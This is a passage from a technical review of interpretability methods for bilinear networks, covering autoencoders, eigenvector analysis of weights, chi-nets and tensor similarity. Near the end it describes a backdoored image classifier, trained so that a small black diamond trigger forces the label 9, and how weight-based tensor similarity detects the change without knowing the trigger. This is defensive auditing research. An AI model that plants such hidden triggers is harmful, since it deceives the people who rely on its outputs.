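and latents for a ⊗ a and b ⊗ b can't supply the last two terms. The atomic version needs another latent for each pair of features that occur together, whereas composite latents can cover several pairs at once. Each version also includes the more restricted ones as special cases, so with ideal training and the same number of latents, more freedom can't increase the error. Synthetic additive activations, like those of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, would make a useful control. If the three versions came out in the same order there, the order would not be evidence of manifolds.

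The cross terms appear in X because the analyst multiplied x by itself, even if the network never multiplies the two features. Good reconstruction of X is therefore not evidence that the network computes with products.

Both papers also compare their method with a TopK autoencoder, which keeps 50 latents in the 2025 paper and 32 in the 2026 paper. The TopK autoencoder's error is measured in x, so both papers convert it to an error in X. For activations of length 1, a small squared error s in x becomes an error of about 2s in X. After the conversion, the bilinear autoencoders had lower errors at most layers. In the 2025 paper's longest run, on 256 million tokens, the bilinear autoencoder's error fell to 0.14 of the squared length of X, which corresponds to an error of about 0.07 in x for an ordinary autoencoder.

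However, in the 2026 comparison the TopK autoencoder uses 32 numbers to describe a token, while the bilinear one uses 8,192, almost all of them nonzero. That is eight times the number of entries in the activation. In general, 2,047 quadratic measurements are enough to determine a vector with 1,024 entries up to its sign, so the code may lose little besides the sign. The error then measures how well a linear decoder can recover X from the code, and does not show that quadratic latents give a shorter description of the activation.

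### Years, drugs and the word "for"

The 2025 paper shows an off-centre circle for the first digits of years and a triangle for shades of meaning of "new". The 2026 paper describes several kinds of pattern in layer 18 of Qwen3.5-0.8B. One latent places the word "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. Another responds to tokens related to the United States, which form small clusters. A third is positive for "for" in "for instance" and "for example" and negative for "for" elsewhere, so its sign is meaningful.

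Dooms and Gauderis spent about an hour inspecting some 50 candidates and picked these examples as the most interesting. They judged that most concepts were represented linearly, though roughly half the candidates showed some additional nonlinear structure. Both papers also show latents that they did not choose for their appearance. Of the six in the 2026 paper, two are mainly linear and four look more like clusters. Of the four in the 2025 paper, one responds to words such as "global" on one side and "believe" on the other, and Dooms and Gauderis suspect that the two groups merely share a subspace.

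The choice of which inputs to plot can also create shapes. The plots in the 2025 paper show only the quarter of the inputs with the strongest activations (64,000 of 256,000). If the points formed a round, featureless cloud and the latent measured distance from its centre, removing the weak activations would leave a ring. Dooms and Gauderis acknowledge in the appendix that the selection can cause an illusory gap. They also argue that visible structure must be present in the activations, because the directions come from the weights and the projection is linear, but this applies only to the position of each point and not to gaps left by missing points. An off-centre circle is harder to explain by selection. Plotting a random sample of inputs beside the selected ones would show whether the selection created the shape seen for a particular latent.

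The shape of a concept may also depend on the model and the latent. Years form a circle in the 2025 paper, but the 2026 paper describes a latent for years in a newer Qwen model as several straight directions in superposition.

Individual latents are not stable either. Dooms and colleagues compared autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty. Matched latents agreed by 15–50%, while the spaces spanned by all the latents agreed by more than 90% at similar sparsity. For fully quadratic latents, this difference arises because rotating the latents into one another leaves X̂ unchanged. Reconstruction therefore determines the space, and only the sparsity penalty favours particular latents within it. Before interpreting a latent, an analyst should check that it reappears in a second training run.

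Neither paper intervenes on the language model. Both leave ablation and steering to future work, so it remains unknown whether the model uses the shapes in the plots.

### Quadratic latents and role-swapped sentences

The doctor–nurse example above shows that a quadratic latent can recover who did what to whom. This works because the activation already contains the order of the nouns and the voice of the verb, which together determine the agent. If the activation instead has separate directions for fillers and roles, all equally active in both sentences, a product of dot products detects only that a filler and a role are both present, as a product of latents does, even if one direction is labelled as the filler and the other as the role.

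Directions for role–filler pairs distinguish the sentences without multiplication. A quadratic latent therefore adds little on simple active sentences, where Zhang and McCoy's linear probes were almost always right.

The weights of a quadratic latent don't show which vector is the role and which is the filler, because exchanging l and r leaves z unchanged and only the symmetric part of W affects the latent. Nothing links the latent for "doctor as agent, nurse as patient" to the one for the reverse, either. An analyst could link them by building l and r from shared filler and role vectors, as a tensor product encoder does with W vec(f ⊗ r), where f is the filler vector and r the role vector, and then test the result on role–filler pairs left out of training. This requires labels for roles and fillers, which bilinear autoencoders were meant to do without.

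Neither paper tests role-swapped inputs. A suitable test would repeat the four doctor–nurse sentences with many different nouns and verbs. A latent that represents the agent should change when the participants swap roles but not when the same event moves from active to passive. The latent should also outperform a linear probe on the same activations, because otherwise the product is unnecessary.

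## Reading feature interactions from the weights of a bilinear layer

A bilinear layer multiplies features as part of the network's own computation, whereas the products in a bilinear autoencoder come from the analyst, and the network may never compute them. The layer's weights determine how much each pair of input directions contributes to any output, so an analyst can read the interactions without running the model on any text. This only works for models that contain bilinear layers, which most models lack.

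For this reason, Sharkey (2023) proposed using bilinear layers as the MLP layers of language models in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*. MLP layers sit between the attention layers, process each token's activation separately, and hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters.

### Why ReLU layers resist the analysis

A standard MLP layer multiplies the activation x by a matrix W, applies ReLU to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Sharkey rewrites the ReLU step as a product, where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry:

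```
ReLU(Wx) = m(x) ⊙ Wx
```

The vector m(x) has a 1 wherever Wx is positive and a 0 elsewhere, so it determines which neurons are active. To explain the layer, an analyst would have to explain m(x) in terms of the input features. But the only general way to find m(x) is to compute the neurons' outputs first, which makes the explanation circular.

As a result, two features have no fixed interaction. Consider a neuron that computes max(0, a + b − c) from the strengths of three features. The interaction of a and b is the output with both present, minus the outputs with only one of them, plus the output with neither:

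```
          both    a only    b only    neither    interaction
c = 0       2        1         1         0            0
c = 1       1        0         0         0            1
c = 2       0        0         0         0            0
```

The interaction of a and b depends on c, and in a real layer it could depend on hundreds of other features. If the neuron computed (a + b − c)² instead, the interaction would be 2 in all three rows. Sharkey calls layers of this type "additively pairwise nonlinear" because each output is a sum of contributions from pairs of features. A bilinear layer is one of these because it replaces m(x) with a second linear map, Vx.

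### From the weights to an interaction matrix

The hidden part of a bilinear layer is

```
g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)
```

Neuron a has one row in each matrix, wₐ and vₐ. Multiplying out its two dot products gives

```
gₐ(x) = (wₐ · x)(vₐ · x) = Σᵢⱼ wₐᵢ vₐⱼ xᵢ xⱼ
```

The numbers bₐᵢⱼ = wₐᵢvₐⱼ form a third-order tensor with one matrix per neuron. A further matrix P maps the neurons to the layer's output. To find what drives the output in a direction u, the analyst adds up the neurons' matrices, weighting each by its effect on u:

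```
u · P g(x) = xᵀ Q x        Q = Σₐ cₐ wₐ vₐᵀ        c = Pᵀu
```

Q is the interaction matrix for u, and its entry qᵢⱼ is the weight of the product xᵢxⱼ. Q has the same form as the matrix of a quadratic latent in the previous section, but it follows from the network's weights without any fitting.

As with a quadratic latent, only the symmetric part of Q affects the output. Since xᵢxⱼ = xⱼxᵢ, the output depends on qᵢⱼ and qⱼᵢ only through their sum, so replacing both entries with their average leaves it unchanged. This discards the antisymmetric part of Q, which is like the form B(x, y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ in the background section. Using the symmetric matrix also removes arbitrary differences between sets of weights, because it stays the same when wₐ and vₐ are exchanged, or when one is doubled and the other halved.

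If the layer has biases, the analyst can append a constant 1 to x and proceed as before. The extra row and column of Q then contain the effects of single features. Without biases, the layer can compute only squares and products.

### What the analyst already knows

The tensor is too large to read entry by entry. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model whose activations have 512 entries and whose MLP layers have 2,048 neurons. The tensor of one layer has 134 million entries, although only 3.1 million weights define it. They describe three procedures for analyzing it, and the choice among them depends on which features are already known.

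With dictionaries for both the input and the output of the layer, an analyst can express the interactions in terms of features. Let dⱼ be the atoms of the input dictionary and zⱼ their latents, and let Q be the interaction matrix for the encoder direction of one output latent. Then

```
xᵀ Q x ≈ Σⱼₖ zⱼ zₖ (dⱼᵀ Q dₖ)
```

The bracket contains one number for each pair of input atoms. Pearce and colleagues used dictionaries of 2,048 atoms, which form about 2.1 million pairs. With 30 latents active on a token, only 465 pairs can contribute. The formula is approximate because the input dictionary does not reconstruct x perfectly. It also predicts the output latent's value before the TopK rule is applied, which may discard that latent.

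If only output features are available, the analyst can compute the eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on of Q, each with an eigenvalue λ, and write the output as a sum of squares:

```
xᵀ Q x = λ₁ (v₁ · x)² + λ₂ (v₂ · x)² + …
```

Keeping the k terms with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value gives the rank-k approximation that best matches the entries of Q. A term with a large eigenvalue may still contribute little to the model's behaviour if activations rarely point along its eigenvector, so the approximation needs checking on real inputs.

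When no features are available, Pearce and colleagues reshape the tensor into a table with one row per output coordinate and one column per pair of input coordinates, then apply a singular value decomposition. Each component consists of an output direction and an interaction matrix, which the analyst can again split into eigenvectors. In a handwritten digit classifier, the most important output direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from digits with a horizontal one (mainly 5). Pearce and colleagues did not find these directions easier to interpret than those for individual digits, but they expect the procedure to be more useful for models with many outputs.

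### An AND gate in eigenvectors

If two features are either 0 or 1, their product x₁x₂ is the logical AND. The difference of squares for x₁x₂ in the previous section comes from the eigenvectors of its symmetric matrix:

```
Q  =  0   ½          Q (1,  1)  =  ( ½, ½)  =   ½ (1,  1)
      ½   0          Q (1, −1)  =  (−½, ½)  =  −½ (1, −1)
```

The eigenvalues are +½ and −½, and the eigenvectors point along the sum and the difference of the two features. With the eigenvectors scaled to length 1, their contributions are

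```
            sum, +½     difference, −½     total
(1, 0)         ¼             −¼              0
(0, 1)         ¼             −¼              0
(1, 1)         1              0              1
(2, 0)         1             −1              0
```

A single feature activates both eigenvectors equally, and their contributions cancel. The positive eigenvector alone does not detect the conjunction, since it gives the same value when both features have strength 1 as when one feature alone has strength 2.

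The two multiplied directions are also recoverable from the eigenvectors. If the eigenvalues are λ and −μ, and s and t are the dot products of x with the eigenvectors, then

```
λs² − μt² = (√λ s + √μ t)(√λ s − √μ t)
```

For the AND gate, the two factors are x₁ and x₂. The factors are unique apart from their scale and order. A quadratic form with two positive eigenvalues cannot be factored this way.

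A pair of opposite eigenvalues is informative only if Q combines several neurons. The matrix of a single neuron describes one product, so it has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, one positive and one negative unless wₐ and vₐ are parallel.

### The negation circuit

The main example from a language model is a circuit in the 33-million-parameter model mentioned above, which Pearce and colleagues trained on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the inputs and outputs of its MLP layers. In layer 4, they found two output latents, which they call "not-good" and "not-bad", that respond to words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". The "not-good" latent makes positive words such as "good" more likely to come next, and the "not-bad" latent makes negative words such as "bad" more likely. Their decoder directions are almost exact opposites, with a cosine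 similarity of −0.975.

For the not-good latent, the strongest interactions were between input features that promote negative words and features for negation. Neither type interacted much with itself, so both must be present, as in an AND gate. If the story so far makes "bad" likely and the current token is "not", the layer promotes "good". The one positive-sentiment feature among the top interactions had the opposite sign. A product of two directions can explain both signs, because reversing the sentiment reverses the product's sign.

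The eigenvalues fit this description. Two stood out, at 0.62 and −0.66. Putting them into the factorisation above gives a product of two directions with a cosine similarity of (0.62 − 0.66) / (0.62 + 0.66), or about −0.03, so the directions are nearly perpendicular, like x₁ and x₂ in the AND gate. The projections of the input features are consistent with this. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so its contributions cancel. Adding a negation feature strongly activates the positive eigenvector.

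Pearce and colleagues then compared the output of these two eigenvectors with the latent's real activation. The correlation was 0.66 over all tokens and 0.76 over tokens on which the latent was active. The two eigenvectors therefore account for about 58% (0.76²) of the variance in the latent's strength when it is active. The full set of eigenvectors reproduces the layer's output in this direction exactly, so the remaining variance presumably comes from the many eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues.

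The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit, so it shows what the method can find but not how often. They also did not remove the two eigenvectors to see whether the model still predicts "good" after "not".

The circuit computes a conjunction of negation and sentiment. It applies the negation to the right word because the layer acts at the token "not" and affects the prediction of the next token. If a single activation represented two adjectives, either of which could be negated, the same product would not show which one the "not" belonged to.

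### Digits and clothes

For image classifiers, the output directions are the classes, so no autoencoder is needed. Pearce and colleagues trained small networks with one bilinear layer on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), then displayed the eigenvectors as images. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. For trousers, the top eigenvector responds mainly to the gap between the legs.

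In an earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only ten eigenvectors per digit in a network with 300 dimensions and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The paper also contains an example of eigenvectors cancelling each other. The images that most activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s, but the top negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, which probably cancels the error. Someone who looked only at the positive eigenvector could conclude that the network confuses 1s with 4s.

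An eigenvector's squared dot product with an input is the same for a pattern and its negative, as with a quadratic latent. Some eigenvectors for the digit 1 combine two slants in this way, one positive and the other negative.

Pearce and colleagues also tested whether eigenvectors can recover a known algorithm. In a public challenge, a network labelled images as "true" if they resembled either a particular image of a 1 or its photographic negative. The method does not apply to the original network, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task. The new network had one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector matched the hidden image. This confirms the method works when the answer has the right form. But the task suits it unusually well, because similarity to an image or its negative is close to a squared dot product.

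The best causal evidence comes from adversarial masks, patterns that cause misclassification when added to an image. The researchers computed masks directly from the eigenvectors, without running the network. These masks lowered accuracy much more than random rearrangements of their pixels did. In networks trained without added noise, the eigenvectors also overfit to pixels near the edge of the image, and masks restricted to those pixels still caused misclassification.

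### Output features in three language models

To go beyond one hand-picked circuit, Pearce and colleagues approximated many output latents by their top eigenvectors. They analysed a layer about two thirds of the way through each of three models: the TinyStories model and two models trained on web text, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. The correlation between the approximation and the latent's activation averaged about 0.65 with one eigenvector and was above 0.75 for most latents with two.

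Pearce and colleagues computed these correlations only over tokens on which the latent is active, because noise dominates the values on other tokens. The approximation therefore predicts how strongly an active latent responds, but not necessarily when a latent becomes active.

Testing only inputs on which the latent is active also hides the difference between a conjunction and its parts. In the AND gate, the positive eigenvector alone is wrong when only one feature is present, but the latent is then inactive, so the test leaves those inputs out. On the remaining inputs, the square of the features' sum can correlate well with their product. A high correlation for one eigenvector is therefore consistent with either a conjunction or a latent that responds to a single direction, with no interaction between different features. An analyst can tell these apart by including inputs with only one of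 the two features and checking whether adding the second eigenvector removes the false responses.

The result depends heavily on how long the sparse autoencoder has trained. Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on one layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before:

| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
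| Mean correlation, two eigenvectors | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The reconstruction error hardly changed, while the correlation more than tripled. A poor low-rank approximation may therefore reflect an undertrained autoencoder rather than a complicated computation in the layer. The correlation was still rising at the end, so users of this method have reason to repeat the analysis with a longer training run.

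This dependence also means that the method is not purely weight-based. The interaction matrix Q comes from the weights, but the direction u usually comes from an autoencoder trained on data. If u is a mixture of two output features, Q is the same mixture of their interaction matrices, and its eigenvectors may describe neither feature. The weights also give an interaction value for pairs of input features that never occur together. Sharkey suggests concentrating on features that do occur together, but identifying them also requires data.

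### When eigenvectors are not features

The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular (or can be chosen so when eigenvalues coincide), but under superposition the network's features are not. Suppose a layer responds to the squares of two features with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Its interaction matrix is

```
1.36   0.48
0.48   0.64
```

The eigenvectors point along (2, 1) and (1, −2), with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. These are the directions of the sum and the difference of the two features, and neither is a feature itself. The matrix would be identical if the layer used two perpendicular features of unequal importance, so we can't tell from the weights which description is correct. An input dictionary might help us tell if its atoms matched one pair of directions.

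The eigenvectors also can't outnumber the dimensions, but the input may have many more features than dimensions. Pearce and colleagues expect this problem to be worst for matrices with many large eigenvalues. They suggest applying sparse dictionary learning to the tensor itself, so that the directions don't have to be perpendicular.

Eigenvectors can merge separate interactions as well. Suppose the output is doctor × agent + nurse × agent. This equals agent × (doctor + nurse), so the matrix has only one positive and one negative eigenvalue, and their eigenvectors combine all three features. The table of interactions between input features still has a separate entry for each pair, so it is better for finding particular pairings when input features are available.

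### A maze-solving agent and gated layers

*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024) applies the method to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent controls a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. Its convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, has bilinear layers in place of the original ReLU layers.

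They first trained a linear probe to detect cheese at one position, then split the probe's weights into patterns over channels (the different filter outputs) and patterns over positions. They used the top channel pattern as the output direction u for the preceding layer. The top positive eigenvector responded most strongly at the cheese but also responded to other parts of the maze, and the top negative eigenvector reduced those other responses, so again the two make sense only together. But the top channel pattern accounts for 30% of the variance in the probe's weights, and it takes 16 patterns to reach 90%, so this only partly explains how the network detects cheese.

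In one ablation, Oozeer and colleagues kept only the top eigenvector for each action in the last fully connected layer, and the agent still solved nearly every maze. This is good evidence that a few directions are enough in that layer. In another, they kept two eigenvectors for each output channel of the convolutional layers and recovered full performance. This follows from the algebra, because each channel is a single product and so has at most two nonzero eigenvalues. They note that individual channels are not an informative choice of output direction.

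Interactions are harder to read from the weights of current language models, mainly because these models mostly use gated layers such as SwiGLU, which apply a nonlinear function to one of the two factors. Training bilinear models instead seems practical. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports that a variant with 500 million parameters needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model, by gradually removing the nonlinear function during further training. They report the converted model's loss but no interaction matrices from it.

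Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, tried to keep a nonlinear gate and still read the weights. With their settings, the gate is

```
σ(y) = (y − 0.01 sgn(y)) / (1 + 0.5 |y|)
```

where sgn(y) is the sign of y. On image classifiers, they computed eigenvectors from the weights and found that the most important ones had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear network. But the gate makes the quadratic form only an approximation. At y = 2, for example, it returns about 1, half of what a bilinear layer would use. Abohwo and Mosen do not report how closely the quadratic form matches the layer's real output, which an analyst would need to know before relying on the eigenvectors. They also trained a small TinyStories model, but analysed only its performance.

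### Roles and fillers in a symmetric matrix

As with quadratic latents, the weights do not mark which of two multiplied directions is the role and which is the filler. An order-sensitive computation is still possible if the activation keeps the participants in separate subspaces. Let the first two entries of x hold the agent and the last two the patient, with doctor = (2, 1) and nurse = (1, 3) as before. The form B from the background section then becomes x₁x₄ − x₂x₃:

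```
                                      x               x₁x₄ − x₂x₃
the doctor treated the nurse     (2, 1, 1, 3)              5
the nurse treated the doctor     (1, 3, 2, 1)             −5
```

Its interaction matrix is symmetric, as it must be:

```
 0     0     0     ½
 0     0    −½     0
 0    −½     0     0
 ½     0     0     0
```

All the nonzero entries of Q link an agent coordinate to a patient coordinate. The eigenvalues are ½, ½, −½ and −½, and every eigenvector has half its squared length in each subspace. The eigenvectors therefore do not show the separation between the subspaces that makes the computation possible. An analyst has to find the subspaces another way, such as with a tensor product encoder, and then check whether the large entries of Q link one to the other. The analyst also has to use the inputs to work out which subspace is "agent" and which is "patient".

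Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, provide some evidence that training can produce neurons that respect such a separation. They divided the input into three blocks and trained networks on a sum of two interactions that share the middle block:

```
y = x₁ᵀ A x₂ + x₂ᵀ B x₃
```

Here each x is a vector, and A and B are fixed matrices. To classify a bilinear neuron, the researchers measured how strongly its two rows read each block. Many neurons were inactive, and the rest specialised in one interaction or the other. In a ReLU network, most neurons read all three blocks. Removing the bilinear neurons that contributed most to the first interaction could eliminate almost all of it while retaining more than 90% of the second. Doing the same in the ReLU network damaged both interactions.

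Nema and colleagues prove that the components of an interaction matrix can develop independently during training, assuming small initial weights, continuous gradient descent and a loss measured directly on the matrix. Their experiment gives the bilinear network an advantage because it can represent the target exactly, while a ReLU network can only approximate it. They caution that their results may not carry over to tasks without a clear algebraic structure.

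The more important limitation for binding is that the researchers supplied the separate blocks. In a language model, earlier layers would have to create them, and the feature directions may overlap. Neither Nema and colleagues nor Pearce and colleagues test inputs in which two participants exchange roles. In a bilinear language model, one could first look for an output latent that distinguishes the two doctor–nurse sentences, then check whether interactions between the agent and patient subspaces account for the difference. If terms within either subspace account for it instead, the layer may only be passing on a distinction already present in single features.

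## Analysing a whole network as a tensor network

A bilinear layer's interaction matrices describe how it combines its inputs, but in a deep network those inputs come from earlier layers. If every layer is bilinear, an analyst can join the layers' tensors and trace a product from the network's input to its output using only the weights. The joined tensor is far too large to write out, so the methods below work with its pieces.

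### Reading a tensor diagram

A tensor network is a set of tensors connected by sums over shared indices. Its diagram has a box for each tensor and a line for each index, so a vector has one line, a matrix two, and a bilinear layer three (two inputs and an output). A line between two boxes stands for multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results over all values of the index. The matrix–vector product Wx and the quadratic form xᵀQx look like this:

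```
──[W]──[x]          [x]──[Q]──[x]
```

The left diagram has one loose line, so the result is a vector, while the right one has none and gives a single number. A line that connects two boxes is called a bond, and the number of values its index can take is the bond dimension.

Engineers also use tensor networks to compress models. Hamreras, Singh and Orus (2025), in *Position*, describe how to reshape a weight matrix into a higher-order tensor and split it into smaller ones. They suggest that the new bonds could help with interpretability. The method leaves the nonlinear functions between layers in place, so it does not turn the whole model into a tensor network.

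### How depth raises the degree

Each output of a bilinear layer is a polynomial of degree two. A second layer multiplies such outputs together, which gives degree four. For example, let the four words below stand for the strengths of four input features:

```
layer 1:   h₁ = doctor · agent          h₂ = nurse · patient
layer 2:   h₁ · h₂ = doctor · agent · nurse · patient
```

Every further layer doubles the degree, so L layers reach degree 2^L. The full tensor needs one input index per factor. With a constant 1 appended to the input, it also covers terms of lower degree, and the number of entries for a single output is

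| Layers | Degree | 10 inputs | 256 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 121 | 66,049 |
| 2 | 4 | 14,641 | 4.4 billion |
| 3 | 8 | 214 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 4 | 16 | 4.6 × 10¹⁶ | 3.6 × 10³⁸ |

Many of these entries are redundant because the order of the factors does not matter, but three layers with 256 inputs still leave about 5 × 10¹⁴ different coefficients. The layers describe the same polynomial with far fewer numbers, roughly 130,000 weights each if a layer consists of two 256 × 256 matrices.

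### χ-nets

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) presents the χ-net, an image classifier that an analyst can treat as a single tensor network. A linear embedding maps the image to a 256-entry vector. Bilinear layers follow, each with a constant appended to its input, and a final linear map gives one score per class.

To turn this into a tensor network, they separate each layer into a cloning step and a core. Cloning makes two copies of the layer's input. It is the only nonlinear step, since doubling x makes x ⊗ x four times as large. The core is the layer's third-order tensor, which is linear in each copy. The top layer needs two copies of the output below it, each of which needs two copies of its own input, and so on down:

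```
            output
              │
            [ f₂ ]
            /    \
        [ f₁ ]  [ f₁ ]
         /  \    /  \
        x    x  x    x
```

Both boxes labelled f₁ have the same weights. The diagram is a tree, which makes it possible to compute properties of the whole tensor one layer at a time.

Normalisation could prevent this construction, because language models usually divide each activation by its own length, which is not a polynomial operation. The χ-net instead divides by an average, which is fixed after training and can be merged into the weights.

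### The ODT algorithm

A singular value decomposition of each layer separately can be misleading, because a layer may produce a large output that later layers do not use. Dooms and colleagues therefore developed ODT (orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation), which ranks the directions at each bond by their weight in the whole network.

Orthogonalisation starts at the input. The algorithm reshapes a core into a matrix with one row per output and factors it as RQ, where the rows of Q are perpendicular and have length 1. It replaces the core with Q and multiplies R into the next core twice, once for each copy of the output that core takes, so the network still computes the same function. If one output was ten times too large, for instance, the factor of ten moves into the next core and becomes 100 wherever that layer squares the output.

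Diagonalisation then works down from the output. At each bond, the algorithm computes a matrix G whose quadratic form vᵀGv gives the share of the whole tensor's squared size that passes through a unit vector v. The lower layers no longer stretch or shrink vectors, so G depends only on the cores above the bond. The eigenvectors of G become the new axes, ranked in importance by their eigenvalues.

Truncation keeps the most important axes at each bond and merges the change into the neighbouring cores. A three-layer network has 15 bonds when unfolded. If each cut removes at most ε²/15 of the tensor's squared size, its relative error is at most ε. To keep the error within 10%, each cut may remove about 0.07% of the squared size. The bound applies to the weights, and Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the classification loss to future work.

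The running time grows with the number of layers times the fourth power of the width, but memory, which grows with the cube of the width, is the tighter limit. A core of width 256 has about 17 million entries. One of width 4,096 would have about 69 billion and take up 275 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers.

### Results on house numbers

Dooms and colleagues tested χ-nets on SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. Their abstract claims accuracy equal to that of comparable networks, but their own results put χ-nets 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points below ReLU networks of the same depth:

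| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ-net | 83.8% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| ReLU network | 85.7% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

ODT removed about 70% of the three-layer network's bond dimensions without reducing accuracy, and about 90% with only a slight reduction. The four bonds had effective dimensions between 2 and 13, where effective dimension measures how many directions carry most of the weight. Decomposing each layer separately gave values between 83 and 229, so it missed most of this low-dimensional structure.

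Much of the structure was linear. In the first two layers, products with the constant made up about 90% of the interaction matrices' size, so those layers mostly add patterns together. This let the researchers trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, where they looked like digits. In one example, the network correctly classified a 3 that resembled a 9. The strongest feature alone would have predicted 9, but many weaker features counted against it.

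The near-linearity also limits what the experiment can show about depth, because a network whose early layers mainly add is close to a single bilinear layer, for which eigenvector analysis already works. Dooms and colleagues expect complex interactions across several layers in deeper models to be harder to interpret, but they did not analyse such a model.

### Comparing whole networks

The same layer-by-layer approach makes it possible to compare two networks. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, define tensor similarity, a version of cosine similarity for the tensors of entire networks. Let each layer compute D(Lx ⊙ Rx), and let L′, R′ and D′ be the matrices of the second network. Starting with the identity matrix as G, the calculation repeats one update per layer:

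```
G  ←  D [ (L G L′ᵀ) ⊙ (R G R′ᵀ) + (L G R′ᵀ) ⊙ (R G L′ᵀ) ] D′ᵀ
```

The bracket has two terms because swapping L and R leaves a layer's output unchanged. Summing the diagonal of the final G gives the dot product of the two full tensors, and the calculation uses nothing larger than a matrix.

The clearest demonstration involves a backdoor, a hidden rule that someone plants during training. The researchers trained a one-layer SVHN classifier to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9, then measured how sharply several similarity scores separated the versions of the network before and after the change. Comparing outputs on clean images gave a separation of only 0.09. Tensor similarity gave 0.24 without using any images, and 0.43 when restricted to the output for 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but an auditor would need to know the trigger to do this.

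For deeper networks, a low score is harder to interpret. The appendix explains that full symmetrisation would destroy the tree, so the method symmetrises each layer separately. Consider two networks that group the same four features differently:

```
(doctor · agent) · (nurse · patient)
(doctor · patient) · (nurse · agent)
```

The two networks give the same output for every input. But their lower layers have no products in common, so the update above returns zero for the lower layer and the similarity is zero. A score of 1 still implies that the networks compute the same function up to scale, but a low score may only mean that they group the factors differently.

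Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also applied tensor similarity to a language model with two attention layers, no MLP layers and 2.9 million parameters. Across 101 checkpoints, it showed distinct stages of training that other scores did not clearly separate. They say their experiments give stronger evidence that the method detects changes than that it identifies the components responsible, and they propose comparing individual paths through a network as a next step.

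### The cost of training a bilinear model

These methods require a network built from polynomials, so the analyst has to train one or convert an existing model. Replacing only the MLP layers does little harm to performance. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared several kinds of MLP layer in transformers with the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation. The log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.648 with bilinear layers and 1.636 with SwiGLU. Bilinear layers achieved about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU.

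Pearce and colleagues made a similar comparison on TinyStories with models of about 30 million parameters. With equal data, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.321 for SwiGLU, which needed 6% less data to match the bilinear model. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. They note that a more efficient implementation could change the second comparison, so the 6% figure is safer to plan with.

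Attention needs replacing as well, because softmax uses exponentials and division. Bilinear attention multiplies two sets of scores between tokens and uses the result to weight a linear map of the activations. One layer is then a polynomial of degree five in its input, and two layers have degree 25. The 500-million-parameter experiments in the previous section covered each combination of SwiGLU or bilinear MLP layers with softmax or bilinear attention. Changing the MLP layers made almost no difference, and the change in attention accounted for nearly all of the 4% extra data.

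The 4% figure is rough for several reasons. The models with bilinear attention had about 10% more parameters. Softmax attention also ran much faster because it had an optimised implementation, but the comparison assumed equal time per step rather than using measured times. Allowing for such problems, the experimenter estimated that the bilinear version could be anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better. At the size of GPT-2 Small, the tensor variants did much worse, possibly because the training code was tuned for softmax at that size. The models also normalised the vectors used to compute attention scores, which is not a polynomial operation, so it remains uncertain how well a strictly polynomial model would perform.

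Bilinear attention could eventually be faster on long texts. Rearranging the multiplication can make the amount of arithmetic grow in proportion to the number of tokens instead of its square. If each attention head uses vectors with 128 entries, the rearranged version needs less arithmetic above about 16,000 tokens (128²). However, bilinear attention can express fewer patterns between tokens than softmax attention can.

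### Converting an existing model

For TinyLlama, whose conversion the previous section mentioned, Pearce and colleagues used a gate with an adjustable parameter β:

```
swish(y) = y · sigmoid(βy)
```

At β = 1 this is the model's original gate. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, so the gate is linear and the layer is bilinear. They lowered β to zero over 120 million tokens and continued training for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher (about 5% higher perplexity) than that of a copy trained on the same data with its original gate. The gap was still shrinking, and they tried only one schedule.

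The converted model keeps its softmax attention, so its weights describe each MLP layer exactly but not the paths between layers. It may also use different circuits from the original model even if its loss is similar, so an analyst has to test any conclusions about the original model on that model.

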